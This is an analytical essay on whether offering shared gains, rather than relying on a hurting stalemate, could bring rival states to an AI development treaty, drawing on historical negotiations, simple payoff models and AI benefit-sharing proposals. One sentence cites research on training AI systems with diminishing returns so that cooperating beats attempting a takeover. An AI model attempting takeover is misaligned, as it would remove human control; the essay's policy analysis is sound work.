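US Secretary of State John Kerry brought Israeli and Palestinian negotiators together from the end of July 2013 to the end of April 2014. In The American Interest's *Inside the Black Box of Israeli-Palestinian Talks* (2017), an Israeli negotiator counts this as the third attempt at a permanent agreement. In INSS's *Lessons from the 2013-2014 Israeli-Palestinian Final Status Negotiations* (2018), a member of the American team says the public on both sides doubted throughout that the talks would work.

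In *When Formal Negotiations Fail*, Ramsbotham and Schiff compared the failed talks with the requirements of four theories of negotiation. To check for an enticing opportunity, they asked whether either side had an option it preferred to the American-led process and the settlement on offer. According to the War Prevention Initiative's summary of the article, both did. The Palestinian leadership preferred to pressure Israel through international institutions, and the Israeli government preferred the status quo to the proposed two-state solution. Ramsbotham and Schiff concluded that there was no hurting stalemate, and that nobody could have crafted an enticing opportunity while those preferences lasted.

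The test improves on asking whether the parties signed, because an observer can look for evidence that a party prefers an alternative while talks are still going on. It also fills a gap in the usual definition, which requires only that an enticing opportunity be better than the status quo. The Palestinian leaders had another plan for changing the status quo, so the offer had to be better than that plan too. More generally, an offer has to beat whatever a party would do instead of signing.

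The evidence doesn't prove that no enticing opportunity was possible. Israel preferred the status quo to one proposal, but it might have accepted another. Still, outsiders did try to make peace more attractive. Kerry promoted a plan to attract roughly $4 billion in private investment to the Palestinian economy. In December 2013 the European Union offered both sides what it called an unprecedented package of political, economic and security support if they reached a final agreement. The European offer was large and public, but it made no visible difference.

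One reason may be that investment and trade didn't address the issues in dispute, which included borders, security, refugees and Jerusalem. Another is that neither leader had a broad coalition behind the negotiations, as the study found. Mahmoud Abbas, the Palestinian president, lacked legitimacy with his own public, and concessions could have brought down Benjamin Netanyahu's government in Israel. Neither side thought the other was serious. *Lessons from the Kerry Peace Initiative* (Schiff, 2015) attributes the failure partly to the substance of the dispute and partly to the mediator, who set an unrealistic goal, treated the parties unevenly and understood their politics poorly. With so many causes, we can't tell from the failure how much difference a better offer would have made.

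### Why good formulas failed

Zartman reviewed a set of conflicts, mostly civil wars, in which the parties had turned down formulas he considers good and fair. He gives four reasons for these refusals.

Some parties were spoilers, who would accept nothing short of winning. His main examples are Jonas Savimbi in Angola and Foday Sankoh in Sierra Leone. No settlement terms could have attracted them, and the governments of both countries reached settlements only after removing them.

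Other parties were in a comfortable stalemate, which they preferred to any terms they could imagine. Most didn't expect to win, but they could endure the fighting, often because a foreign supporter was paying for it. Their leaders suffered little, even where the population suffered badly.

In several wars, a party was too disorganised to have clear political goals, and Zartman describes some of these parties as collections of bandits. Others broke up as a deal came closer because individual leaders saw a chance to grab something for themselves. Some governments were also too weak and divided to recognise and accept a good offer.

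The last reason is poor mediation. Mediators accepted a ceasefire when they needed a settlement, neglected the issues in dispute, gave up too early, or were unwilling to use incentives and sanctions.

The finding about comfort is the strongest evidence against the idea that attraction can work alone. In Angola, Mozambique, El Salvador and elsewhere, parties first rejected the formula that they later accepted to end the war. If the formula was roughly the same both times, its attractiveness can't explain why they changed their minds. The status quo had become worse, or seemed to have. Zartman does say that formulas needed some "tinkering and tailoring" along the way, and those changes may have mattered. Still, the cases strongly suggest that parties often won't accept a good offer until the status quo is bad.

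Zartman also finds that threats of loss work better than inducements. Aid packages generally appeared alongside negative pressure, and mediators used them less widely and less effectively than sanctions. He connects this to prospect theory, which holds that people weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. The exception was development that was part of the original formula. It could remain attractive even before anyone had received it, because dropping it would feel like a loss. A gain may therefore attract a party more once the party has begun to count on it.

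### The Antarctic Treaty, 1959

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica in the 1950s, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of a British party trying to land at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims, but both kept open the possibility of making one.

The International Geophysical Year, a programme of coordinated research on the Earth, ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Twelve countries set up stations in and around Antarctica, on the informal understanding that nothing they did there would strengthen or weaken any territorial claim. This let scientists work across the continent while its ownership remained unsettled. In May 1958, while the programme was still running, President Eisenhower invited the other eleven governments to negotiate a treaty. All twelve signed it on 1 December 1959.

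The treaty made the temporary arrangement permanent. Article II continues the freedom of research that applied during the Geophysical Year, and Article IV sets the claims aside without ruling on them. Other articles ban military bases and nuclear explosions, and let each of the original signatories inspect any station at any time. Each country ran and paid for its own stations, unlike in CERN or ITER, which are joint projects with shared facilities.

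Nobody was in a hurting stalemate. The gain was visible before the negotiations because the twelve governments were already enjoying it. When the programme ended, they risked losing an arrangement that worked, so the offer had some of the force that Zartman finds in threatened losses. The Soviet Union also planned to keep its stations, and Western governments worried that the Cold War would spread to an empty continent. This worry added pressure to agree, though much less than the pain of a war would have.

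Scientists had shown that they could cooperate in Antarctica without a treaty, but they couldn't provide any assurance that the continent would stay free of weapons and new territorial claims. The treaty was needed for that assurance. Scientific cooperation mostly supplied a working model and some goodwill.

Antarctica therefore seems a better example than Madrid of gains bringing rivals to negotiate. But it is a limited example, because the signatories gave up very little. The continent had no permanent population, no industry, and no resource that anyone could profitably extract at the time. The governments promised not to put missiles there, but they had little reason to want to.

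### Peaceful nuclear technology

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 offered a gain to countries that gave up the option of nuclear weapons. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. In Article VI, the nuclear powers also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Peaceful nuclear technology had been available for more than a decade by then, so it was a weaker reason to sign. The United States had supplied research reactors since the 1950s under its Atoms for Peace programme. India never joined the treaty, but it had already received a research reactor from Canada and heavy water from the United States, and it used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. The United States did not require most buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear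 facilities until it passed a law in 1978. The main group of supplier countries adopted a similar condition in 1992, but exempted India in 2008.

So Article IV offered a gain that an outsider could often obtain anyway, and it's hard to name a country that gave up a weapons programme to get it. Many signatories had no such programme, or relied on an ally for protection. Industrial countries such as West Germany and Japan feared that the treaty would handicap their civilian nuclear industries, and Article IV reassured them that it wouldn't. Removing an objection in this way can be as useful in a negotiation as adding an attraction.

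Sharing civilian nuclear technology also carried a risk. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann studied civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from the second half of the twentieth century and found that countries that received more civilian assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. An AI treaty would carry a similar risk if it offered access to the technology it was meant to restrain.

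### Paying for the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet radiation. Scientists had reported a large hole in the layer over Antarctica two years earlier, and rich countries had grown alarmed. But India and China didn't sign in 1987. They hadn't caused the damage, used very little of the chemicals per person, and expected to need them in refrigerators for hundreds of millions of people. If both had stayed out, their growing use of the chemicals could eventually have undone much of what the other countries achieved.

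Governments met in London in June 1990 and added a Multilateral Fund to the Montreal Protocol to pay developing countries for the extra cost of switching to substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if India and China joined. The negotiators had in effect offered $80 million for the two countries to join. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

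The terms included more than money. Developing countries already had ten extra years to comply. The amended protocol stated that their ability to meet their obligations would depend on receiving the finance and technology rich countries had promised. Developing countries also got half the seats on the committee that runs the fund. The protocol penalized countries that stayed outside by restricting trade with them in the controlled chemicals. The fund pays for approved projects as they go ahead, which is an early form of staged payment.

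This is the strongest evidence among the cases here that a gain can bring reluctant states into a treaty when they aren't hurting. The money went only to members, and the donors designed the offer for particular holdouts, who accepted it within two years. But the trade restrictions also gave the holdouts a reason to join, and nobody can say what the fund would have achieved without them.

The fund was also added to an existing treaty. It filled a gap in the membership but played no part in starting the original negotiations. The sums were small too. Even the $965 million that governments later agreed on for 2024–26, a large increase, is only about $320 million a year, shared among all the developing countries that qualify. And the donors weren't paying a rival to give up a technology the rival thought might decide the balance of power.

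### Do linked offers raise the chance of agreement?

Individual cases can't show how often an attractive offer works. To estimate that, a researcher needs to study failed negotiations as well as successful ones, and failed negotiations leave fewer records.

In *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), Paul Poast collected data on both failed and successful negotiations over European military alliances between 1860 and 1945. He studied offers to add trade concessions to an alliance, a form of issue linkage, which means negotiating separate subjects as one package. Governments may have offered trade mainly to partners who were likely to agree anyway, so Poast used matching, which compares negotiations that included such an offer with otherwise similar ones that didn't. He found that trade offers substantially increased the chance of agreement.

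Matching can account only for differences that a researcher has measured, and a government may have known that its partner was keen in ways that no later dataset records. The bigger problem for AI is that states negotiating an alliance usually have a common enemy and want each other to be strong. Rivals negotiating limits on a technology worry about strengthening each other, so a trade concession that pleases an ally may look dangerous to offer an opponent.

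Christina Davis, in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004), studied American negotiations with Japan and Europe over farm trade between 1970 and 1999. She found that governments opened their protected markets further when formal trade rounds tied agriculture to other subjects, and she attributes this to domestic politics. Farmers do most of the lobbying when farming is the only topic, but including manufactured goods gives exporters a reason to argue for concessions on farming and involves more ministries. Her finding supports asking what an offer gives to the people who could block it, although the parties she studied were trading partners and mostly allies.

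Both studies suggest that adding gains helps, and neither contradicts Zartman's finding that inducements usually come with pressure. European governments sought alliances because they feared an attack, and exporters in a trade round feared losing markets. There is no comparable statistical evidence on rivals negotiating security limits while neither is hurting.

### The cases side by side

The answers below are judgements, and several of them could reasonably go the other way.

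| Case | Was anyone hurting? | Was the gain visible before talks? | Did it open or close them? | Could the parties have had it without agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second Sinai agreement, 1975 | Yes, after the 1973 war | Partly; the mediator added much of it later | Helped to close | Some of the aid, probably not all |
| Madrid, 1991 | Yes, though unevenly | Yes | Helped to open, with pressure | No; Washington tied the loan guarantees to its terms |
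| Cambodia, outside powers, 1990 | Not much, on Amer's account | Yes, as better relations | Probably both | Only in part |
| Peru–Ecuador, 1998 | Yes, after the 1995 war | No; negotiators developed it during the talks | Helped to close | Mostly not |
| Kerry talks, 2013–14 | Not enough to move them | In part; the European offer came later | The talks failed | No, for the European package |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No, but there was some fear | Yes; they already had it | Helped to open and close | The science yes, the assurance no |
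| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article IV, 1968 | No stalemate; fear of nuclear spread | Yes | Helped to close | Often, until suppliers tightened their rules |
| Multilateral Fund, 1990 | India and China were not | Not before 1987 | Brought in holdouts | No |

Gains helped to close negotiations more often than they opened them, which agrees with Zartman. The cases where gains most plausibly opened talks without a hurting stalemate are Antarctica and the outside powers in Cambodia, and in both the parties gave up something they could easily spare. Most of the successful cases also involved a background threat of war, a trade restriction or the loss of a supporter.

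But eight cases chosen because they are well known can't show how common these patterns are. Zartman says few if any studies have looked at early settlements. He suspects that disputes tend to end either at a low level, where they are fairly easy to solve, or after they have become intense. Researchers who start from a list of wars will find only the intense ones. If two governments settle a quarrel over a river because they both want a dam, nobody records it as a conflict, so it never counts as an example of a settlement driven by shared gains. Enticing opportunities may seem rare partly because researchers have looked for them where people were already suffering.

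States routinely sign trade, aviation and research agreements without a hurting stalemate. If all of these count as mutually enticing opportunities, such opportunities are extremely common. But they are little evidence that shared gains could bring about AI agreements, because most of these agreements don't require a government to limit something it considers vital to its security.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because attractive offers that failed are easier to forget than successful treaties. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities, spread the peaceful benefits of atomic energy, and eventually replace national weapons programmes. The Soviet Union rejected it, partly because it would have had to accept controls while the Americans still had the bomb. A list of existing treaties would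 leave out this offer, even though it resembles a possible AI bargain more closely than the Antarctic Treaty does.

A better study would start with disputes between rivals while the disputes were still mild, and include every serious offer of shared gains, whether or not it led to talks. Researchers would record how much each side was hurting before looking at the outcome. Poast's work on alliances shows that researchers can find failed negotiations in the archives, but nobody appears to have done this for security agreements between rivals.

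## How to work out whether an offer beats the status quo

Several parties in the failed negotiations Zartman studied later accepted a formula much like one they had already turned down, because waiting had become worse for them. A simple calculation shows why this happens, and how much better an offer has to be when a pause has made waiting comfortable. The numbers in the examples below are invented, and nobody could measure most of them for a real government. They help show which parts of an offer matter most, and which arguments about AI treaties depend on a hidden assumption.

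### The signing rule

A party signs if it expects to do better with the treaty than without it. Zartman treats the value of the status quo as a reservation price, meaning the least that a party will accept. The value of the treaty, T, has four parts:

T = d·b + s − c

- **b** is the promised benefit, such as money or access to technology.
- **d** is the chance, in the party's own estimate, that the benefit will arrive.
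- **s** is the safety that the party expects to gain.
- **c** is the cost of the limits it accepts.

The party signs if T is greater than q, its status quo value. All values are in the same arbitrary units, measured from the party's position today. Since q is what the party expects if it signs nothing, it has to include what the party expects from any other plan, such as the Palestinian leadership's campaign in international institutions during the Kerry talks.

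Suppose b = 30, s = 10 and c = 15. The treaty is then worth 30d − 5, which is −5 if the benefit never arrives.

If both sides are in a race that harms them, q might be −20. The party then signs even if it expects no benefits, because −5 is better than −20. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) offers one reason why racing can push q so low. It models states that are unsure whether their rivals want to take territory from them. They arm to deter an attack, but paying for the arms makes the status quo less valuable to them, which makes other states less secure.

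Now suppose a pause has made the situation tolerable and q has risen to 5. The party signs only if d is above 1/3. If the pause is comfortable and q is 15, d has to be above 2/3. The treaty is the same in all three cases, but the party needs much more confidence in it as waiting becomes easier. In general, d has to exceed (q + c − s)/b. Once q reaches 25, even a certain benefit isn't enough.

Each party makes this calculation with its own numbers. If the leading side has a q of 15, the trailing side has a q of 5, and both think the benefit has an even chance of arriving, the trailing side will sign but the leader won't. A designer should therefore start with the party that is most comfortable waiting.

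The rule overstates the case for the treaty by treating the added safety as certain, although that safety depends on the rival keeping its promises. If a party in the tolerable pause thinks its rival has only a 50% chance of complying, s is worth 5 instead of 10, and the threshold for d rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

The rule also ignores delay. Lieshout (1992) assumes in *Neo-institutional realism* that states value a payoff less the later it comes. Limits on AI development would start soon after signing, while the benefits might take years. If the party discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, a benefit of 30 that arrives after five years is worth about 18 today. The threshold in the tolerable pause then rises to about 0.56.

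### Losses weigh more than gains

The rule so far treats a loss of 15 as cancelling a gain of 15, but people usually give losses more weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles and sure amounts, mostly involving a few hundred dollars or less. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted an equal chance of winning $202. The researchers also fitted a curve to each student's choices, and in the median estimate, losing a dollar mattered 2.25 times as much as gaining one.

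If a government weighs the cost of limits in the same way, c rises from 15 to 33.75. In the tolerable pause, the threshold for d rises from 1/3 to about 0.96, so the government would have to be almost certain of receiving the benefit. In the comfortable pause, even certainty would not be enough.

These results are sensitive to the weight, and 2.25 is fairly high. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports a lower estimate, 1.31, from a 2018 analysis of 17 studies of financial lotteries. The table shows how high d must be under each weight.

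| Situation | Losses weighted 1 | 1.31 | 1.955 | 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painful race (q = −20) | Any d | Any d | Any d | 0.13 |
| Tolerable pause (q = 5) | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Comfortable pause (q = 15) | 0.67 | 0.82 | Impossible | Impossible |

The 0.13 in the top row disappears if the government also gives extra weight to the losses it expects from racing, as it presumably would.

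Zartman argued that threats work better than inducements because of loss aversion, and the rule shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a mediator can either add 10 to the promised benefit or threaten a party with a loss of 10 if it refuses to sign. If the party thinks the benefit has an even chance of arriving, the larger promise adds 5 to the value of the treaty. If the party fully believes the threat, the value of the status quo falls by 22.5. If it only half believes the threat, the value falls by 11.25, which is still more than twice the effect of the promise.

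A designer who wants to rely on attraction instead of threats can make the limits less burdensome. With losses weighted at 2.25, raising the benefit from 30 to 35 lowers the threshold in the tolerable pause from 0.96 to 0.82, while reducing the burden of the limits from 15 to 10 lowers it to 0.58. So it may be worth giving up some of the promised benefits to reduce that burden, provided the limits still give enough safety.

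What a government counts as a loss may also depend on how the treaty describes the limits. A cap on systems that nobody has built yet may hurt less than an order to shut down systems that are already earning money, because the cap takes away only something the government expected to have. The exception would be a government that has already planned its economy or defences around the unbuilt systems.

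A government might give losses either more or less weight than the students did. The students were choosing between modest sums for themselves, whereas governments decide through committees, with advisers whose job is to resist this kind of bias. But the companies that would lose from limits on AI can organise to oppose them, while the people who would gain may not know it yet.

The same experiment complicates the idea that a party in pain will sign. When a loss was at least as likely as not, the students chose the gamble over a sure loss 87 per cent of the time. They chose the gamble over a sure gain only 10 per cent of the time when the odds of a gain were the same. A government that thinks it is losing the AI race may therefore gamble on a breakthrough even if a treaty would leave it better off on average. This resembles Mitchell's entrapment, in which losses keep a party fighting. The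 signing rule doesn't account for this because q is a single number that doesn't reflect how uncertain the party's prospects are.

### When a rival's gain counts as a cost

Governments may also care about how much their rivals gain, since a rival that grows stronger today could be a threat later. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended the realist view that states find it hard to cooperate because no authority above them enforces agreements. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, Grieco says a state will stay out of an arrangement that offers it large gains if it believes its partners will gain more.

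Suppose each side values a treaty at its own gain minus 0.6 times its rival's gain. If a treaty gives one side 10 and its rival 20, the side with 10 values it at 10 − 12 = −2 and refuses. Doubling both gains lowers that side's value to 20 − 24 = −4. But if the two sides split the original 30 equally, each values the treaty at 15 − 9 = 6, and both can sign.

With this weight, each side needs more than 37.5 per cent of the total, however large the total is. If the weight rises to 0.9, each side needs more than about 47 per cent, which leaves little room for error. Offering everybody more after a refusal could therefore make things worse, and a designer would do better to change the split.

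Grieco's own formula makes a side more willing to sign, because it subtracts a share of the gap between the two gains instead of the same share of the rival's whole gain. If the share is 0.6, a side that gains 10 while its rival gains 20 values the treaty at 10 − 6 = 4. Doubling both gains raises this to 8, and splitting the original gains equally raises it to 15. The side signs in all three cases. It would refuse the original treaty, as it did above, only if the share were more than 1. Whether an uneven treaty fails therefore depends heavily on how much the governments mind the difference, and nobody knows how much they do.

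Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco neglects the status quo. A state might resent how much an ally gains from an alliance but join anyway, because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. The same reasoning applies to an AI race. Suppose again that the treaty is worth 10 to one side and 20 to its rival, but that both expect −20 without it. Compared with the status quo, they gain 30 and 40. The side that gains less still has 30 − 24 = 6 after subtracting 0.6 times its rival's gain, so it signs.

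Escaping a shared disaster benefits both sides equally, so the uneven part of the treaty matters less. A pause removes that shared benefit. If the status quo is worth 5 to each side, they gain 5 and 15 from the treaty, and the side that gains less ends up at 5 − 9 = −4. A pause can therefore make a government more sensitive to how the gains are divided, even if its trust in its rival hasn't fallen.

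Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states, but matter much less when there are more competitors or when the states weren't in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. Neither exception is reassuring here, because the United States and China come close to the two-state case, and a pause may put them back in a prisoner's dilemma by removing the fear of a collision.

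Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect weakens as the number of states grows. That might be a reason to bring more countries into an AI treaty, but adding them would help only if they were serious competitors. Adding fifty countries that can't build advanced AI wouldn't change how the United States and China see each other.

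How much a government cares about relative gains can also change. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) models this concern as a result of the constraints that states face. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay for political science students, draws on Powell's later work to explain that the concern depends on states' security, including whether attack is easier than defence. So the 0.6 in the example would be higher if a rival could turn its gains into weapons, and lower if it couldn't. Whoever designs the offer can't change the rivalry but can choose benefits that are hard to use against anyone.

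The essay takes a harder line than Powell. It argues that whenever states divide something valuable, a better deal for one is a worse deal for the other, and later goodwill doesn't change this. Its example is the 1993 agreement in which India and China reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border, which left India with less than it wanted. The argument fits some parts of an AI treaty, such as a limit on total computing power, where each extra unit for one country is one less for the other. But it fits poorly with the safety a treaty might bring, because both countries benefit when neither has a serious accident. A government that focused on the computing limits could miss most of what it stood to gain from a treaty.

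### Would vast AI wealth make compromise easier?

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks the size of the potential gains could change how rivals bargain. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), a talk whose argument he repeated in a 2024 essay with the same title, compares ordinary growth with the growth that advanced AI might bring. Suppose two parties start with equal shares and the total grows by 50 per cent. If one takes 90 per cent of the new total, the other ends up poorer than before. But if the total grows a thousandfold, even a party that gets only 10 per cent ends up 200 times as rich as before.

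Drexler concludes that securing a reasonable share should matter more than getting the largest one. Trying to take nearly everything would add little to what a party already had and could start a conflict in which the party lost far more.

To test this, suppose a party can either accept a guaranteed half of the total or take an even chance of getting everything or nothing. Suppose too that it values an amount x at x/(x + 10), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before and the value never quite reaches 1.

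If the total is 2, the certain half is worth 1/11, or about 0.091, and the gamble is worth half of 2/12, or about 0.083, so the certain half is only about 1.09 times as good. If the total is 1,000, the certain half is worth about 0.980 and the gamble about 0.495, so the certain half is about 1.98 times as good. At this larger total, a party would need a 99 per cent chance of winning everything before it preferred to gamble.

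In fact, it would accept far less than half. If the total is 1,000, it would value a certain 9.8 as much as an even chance of getting everything. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* uses similar reasoning to argue that companies should train AI systems to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, so that a small offer would make cooperating better for them than attempting a takeover. Developers may be able to give an AI system preferences like these, but a treaty designer has to work with the preferences that governments already have.

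Drexler's argument depends on those preferences. If a party values every unit equally, which economists call linear utility, a certain 500 is worth the same as an even chance of 1,000, and compromise has no advantage however large the total. Compromise regains some advantage if fighting would destroy part of the total. If it would destroy a tenth, the certain half is about 1.11 times as good as the gamble. But that ratio is the same for a total of 2 as for a total of 1,000, so abundance makes no difference.

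Diminishing returns don't always make a larger share matter less as total wealth grows. Economists often assume that people value money logarithmically, so each doubling adds the same value. On that assumption, moving from 50 to 90 per cent of the total is worth as much in a rich world as in a poor one. Drexler concedes this in a footnote to the essay, but replies that people judge outcomes from their current position. Somebody who lives on $100,000 a year would be far more excited about getting $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million.

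That seems right about personal spending but is less convincing about governments, which want wealth partly for the power it gives them over other governments. This power depends on a government's share of wealth, so making everyone richer doesn't create more of it. Drexler acknowledges that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He also argues that countries with unequal resources could still be secure if they had good enough defences, but says this needs further investigation. His argument is therefore likely to appeal more to a finance ministry than to a security service, which may be able to block the treaty.

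Drexler also assumes that leaders make a single decision about the whole expansion, and notes that a series of smaller decisions would be different. This complicates a treaty that delivers its benefits in stages to build trust, because each stage could feel like a new argument over a modest increase. The parties might avoid this by agreeing on the shares at the start and staging only the delivery.

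If governments do value wealth in the way Drexler hopes, bigger promises can't make up for doubts about delivery, though he doesn't draw this consequence. Governments would be more attracted to a modest benefit they believe in than to a spectacular one they doubt. Using the same formula, a promise of 1,000 with a 50 per cent chance of delivery is worth about 0.495. Increasing the promise to 10,000 raises its value only to about 0.4995, while keeping it at 1,000 and raising the chance of delivery to 60 per cent raises its value to about 0.594.

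### What a pause gives up

The wealth in Drexler's argument arrives only if somebody continues to develop AI. A pause may therefore be less comfortable than it looks, because while it lasts people go without whatever medicines, products and scientific discoveries development would have produced. The pause would then give a treaty something to offer, since a treaty could provide some of these benefits by letting development continue under rules that both sides trusted.

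In the signing rule, the released gains belong in b, because the party receives them only if the treaty works. If they are worth 15, b rises from 30 to 45, and the threshold for d in the comfortable pause falls from 2/3 to about 0.44. Subtracting them from q as well would count them twice. But q should fall if the pause leaves the party worse off than it is today, for example because its AI companies are losing customers and laying people off.

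This is probably the best reason to think attraction could work during a pause. Governments that had expected rapid growth from AI might also feel its absence as a loss, much as the parties in Zartman's cases did when promised development didn't arrive.

But either side can end this disadvantage of pausing, like the others, by resuming development alone, so the resulting gains give it no reason to sign a treaty.

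The strength of this reply depends on what the other side would do. Suppose resuming is worth 25 if the rival stays paused, but −20 if the rival also resumes and the race starts again. If the chance that the rival follows is p, resuming is worth 25 − 45p. When the pause is worth 15, resuming is better only if p is below about 22 per cent. If frustration reduces the value of the pause to 0, resuming is better whenever p is below about 56 per cent.

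The frustration that makes a treaty more attractive also makes restarting more tempting. It favours the treaty only if each side expects the other to restart soon after it does. Restarting would then bring back the race without giving either side a lasting advantage, so neither could safely enjoy the gains without an agreement. If one side thinks it could restart and stay ahead, or restart without the other noticing for a year, it has a better option than signing. The value of that option becomes its q, which the treaty has to beat.

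A formal pause between states would discourage restarting, because a government that restarted would be breaking an agreement and could lose the trust it needed for a larger one. The company halts of 2026 had no such deterrent.

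## Offering a share of AI's benefits

The signing rule treated the benefit of a treaty as a single number, but a real offer would be of something specific. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the possibilities into three forms: sharing the resources used to build AI systems, such as computing power; sharing access to finished systems; and sharing the profits. The report is mainly about helping poorer countries and winning partners, and covers rivals much less.

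### Resources, access and profits

A treaty needs benefits that the giver can withhold from states that don't sign or don't comply. The three forms can't be neatly sorted by whether the giver can withhold them, so the table splits them into more specific offers. The judgements about withholding are rough.

| Benefit | Who could deliver it | Can the giver withhold it? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
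| Rented computing power | Cloud companies, governments, an international pool | Yes, at any time | Someone trains a dangerous model on it |
| Chips | Chip companies, with their government's permission | Only before delivery | The same, with less oversight |
| Data, training methods and skills | Companies, universities, international bodies | Hardly, once people have them | They help every developer, including a rival |
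| Use of a model on the developer's own computers | The developer, perhaps with a subsidy | Yes, at any time | Misuse |
| A model to download | The developer | No | Misuse that nobody can stop |
| Money or company shares | Companies, governments, an international fund | Future payments, yes | The profits never come, or the money buys chips |

**Resources.** Governments could pool computing power, much as states share the physics laboratory CERN, or pay for developers in poorer countries to rent it. Renting suits a treaty better than handing over chips because a cloud company can end the service if a member breaks the rules, and could monitor customers' use to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. Controls built into chips might one day allow similar checks after delivery, but Dennis and colleagues say these controls need substantial further research.

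Computing power, AI engineers and internet access are often of little use without one another. A country with plenty of computing power but few AI engineers can't do much with it, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. Training more engineers helps only if they stay, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. So an offer of computing power alone may be worth much less to the recipient than it costs the giver.

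In January 2025 a standard ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. Developers could charge less there, or governments could subsidise the price. The US export credit agency already finances purchases of American AI technology, but it authorised only about $8 million for this between January 2020 and September 2023.

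Access to an ordinary chatbot would fail one test of an enticing opportunity, that the gain depends on agreement. Developers can withhold models that run on their own computers, and in January 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in China, Russia and Iran, among other countries. But developers can't take back a model that someone has downloaded, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times in all. Access to the most capable models might pass the test, but those are the models governments are most reluctant to share.

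**Profits.** Sharing profits lets recipients spend the money on whatever they need most. Under the Windfall Clause, which the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2019, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Governments could instead tax AI profits and spend the revenue on foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally.

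The shares' advantage over the Windfall Clause is that they already exist when a treaty is signed. But they would also give the recipients a reason to want the limits lifted, because if a pause holds down the companies' profits, every country that relies on the dividends loses income.

### What a pause leaves to share

Moving computing power away from the leading developers could slow progress at the frontier, which Dennis and colleagues count as a drawback. This drawback largely disappears in a pause, because slower progress is the aim.

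If developers stop training larger models, some of their machines become available to run existing models for hospitals, schools and laboratories in other countries. This benefit could start soon after signing, and recipients would not have to trust a forecast about future wealth. Long contracts for this work would also make it a little harder to restart training suddenly, because some of the machines would be busy.

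However, somebody would have to compensate the machines' owners, who could otherwise use them to serve paying customers. A company expecting a short pause would want its machines back soon. The treaty would also have to define "running existing models" carefully, because developers use existing models to generate training data for new ones.

### Two audiences

Most states have no company that develops the most advanced AI. A treaty might bar them from training very large models, reselling restricted chips, or hosting data centres for foreign developers trying to escape the limits. Many would never have done these things. In the signing rule, the limits therefore count little against signing, and dependable access to good models might outweigh them. These states' signatures still matter, because a developer that wants to avoid the limits needs only one country with enough chips and electricity.

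Some of these states could demand a lot in return. The United States had to coordinate its chip controls with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea because the supply chain runs through them. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) suggests that India could use the size of its market to demand both the most advanced systems and the means to develop its own. The second demand would be hard to reconcile with a treaty meant to limit the number of frontier developers.

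A rival with its own frontier industry is much harder to attract. China has its own chatbots and cloud companies, so a treaty would have to offer it something it can't build or buy.

Advanced chips are the obvious thing to offer China, since American export controls keep many of them out of the country. They are also the riskiest, because they would help China catch up in the technology the treaty is meant to limit. The offer would lose value as Chinese companies learned to make better chips.

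Market access would be harder to turn into a military advantage. Each government could let the other's companies sell certain AI products to its citizens, or stop pressing other countries to exclude those companies. The companies would then have a reason to lobby for the treaty, as exporters did in the farm trade negotiations that Davis studied. But each government would have to accept its rival's software in its economy, and its security services would probably object.

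The remaining possibility is to promise competitors a share of later gains. Dennis and colleagues suggest that if the United States gained an extremely dominant position in AI, it might offer competitors limited, conditional benefits to reassure them that their basic economic and security interests were safe. A promise like this, made before anyone was dominant, would replace a gamble on winning everything with a guaranteed share, which is the trade Drexler recommends. But the winner would have to keep the promise when it had little to fear from breaking it.

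### Sharing the prize, or the means of winning it

Benefit-sharing can make a race less or more likely. A trailing state has less to fear from losing if it is promised part of the winnings. But Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) in which sharing technology can narrow the gap and tempt the trailing state into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

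In a made-up example, winning the race is worth 100 and taking part costs 15. A trailing state with a 10 per cent chance of winning expects 10 − 15 = −5, so it stays out. If the leader then shares technology that raises this chance to 30 per cent, the trailing state expects 30 − 15 = 15, so it joins the race.

The leader could prevent this by also promising the trailing state 20 if it stays out. This works only if the trailing state thinks the leader is at least 75 per cent likely to pay; otherwise, racing is the better choice.

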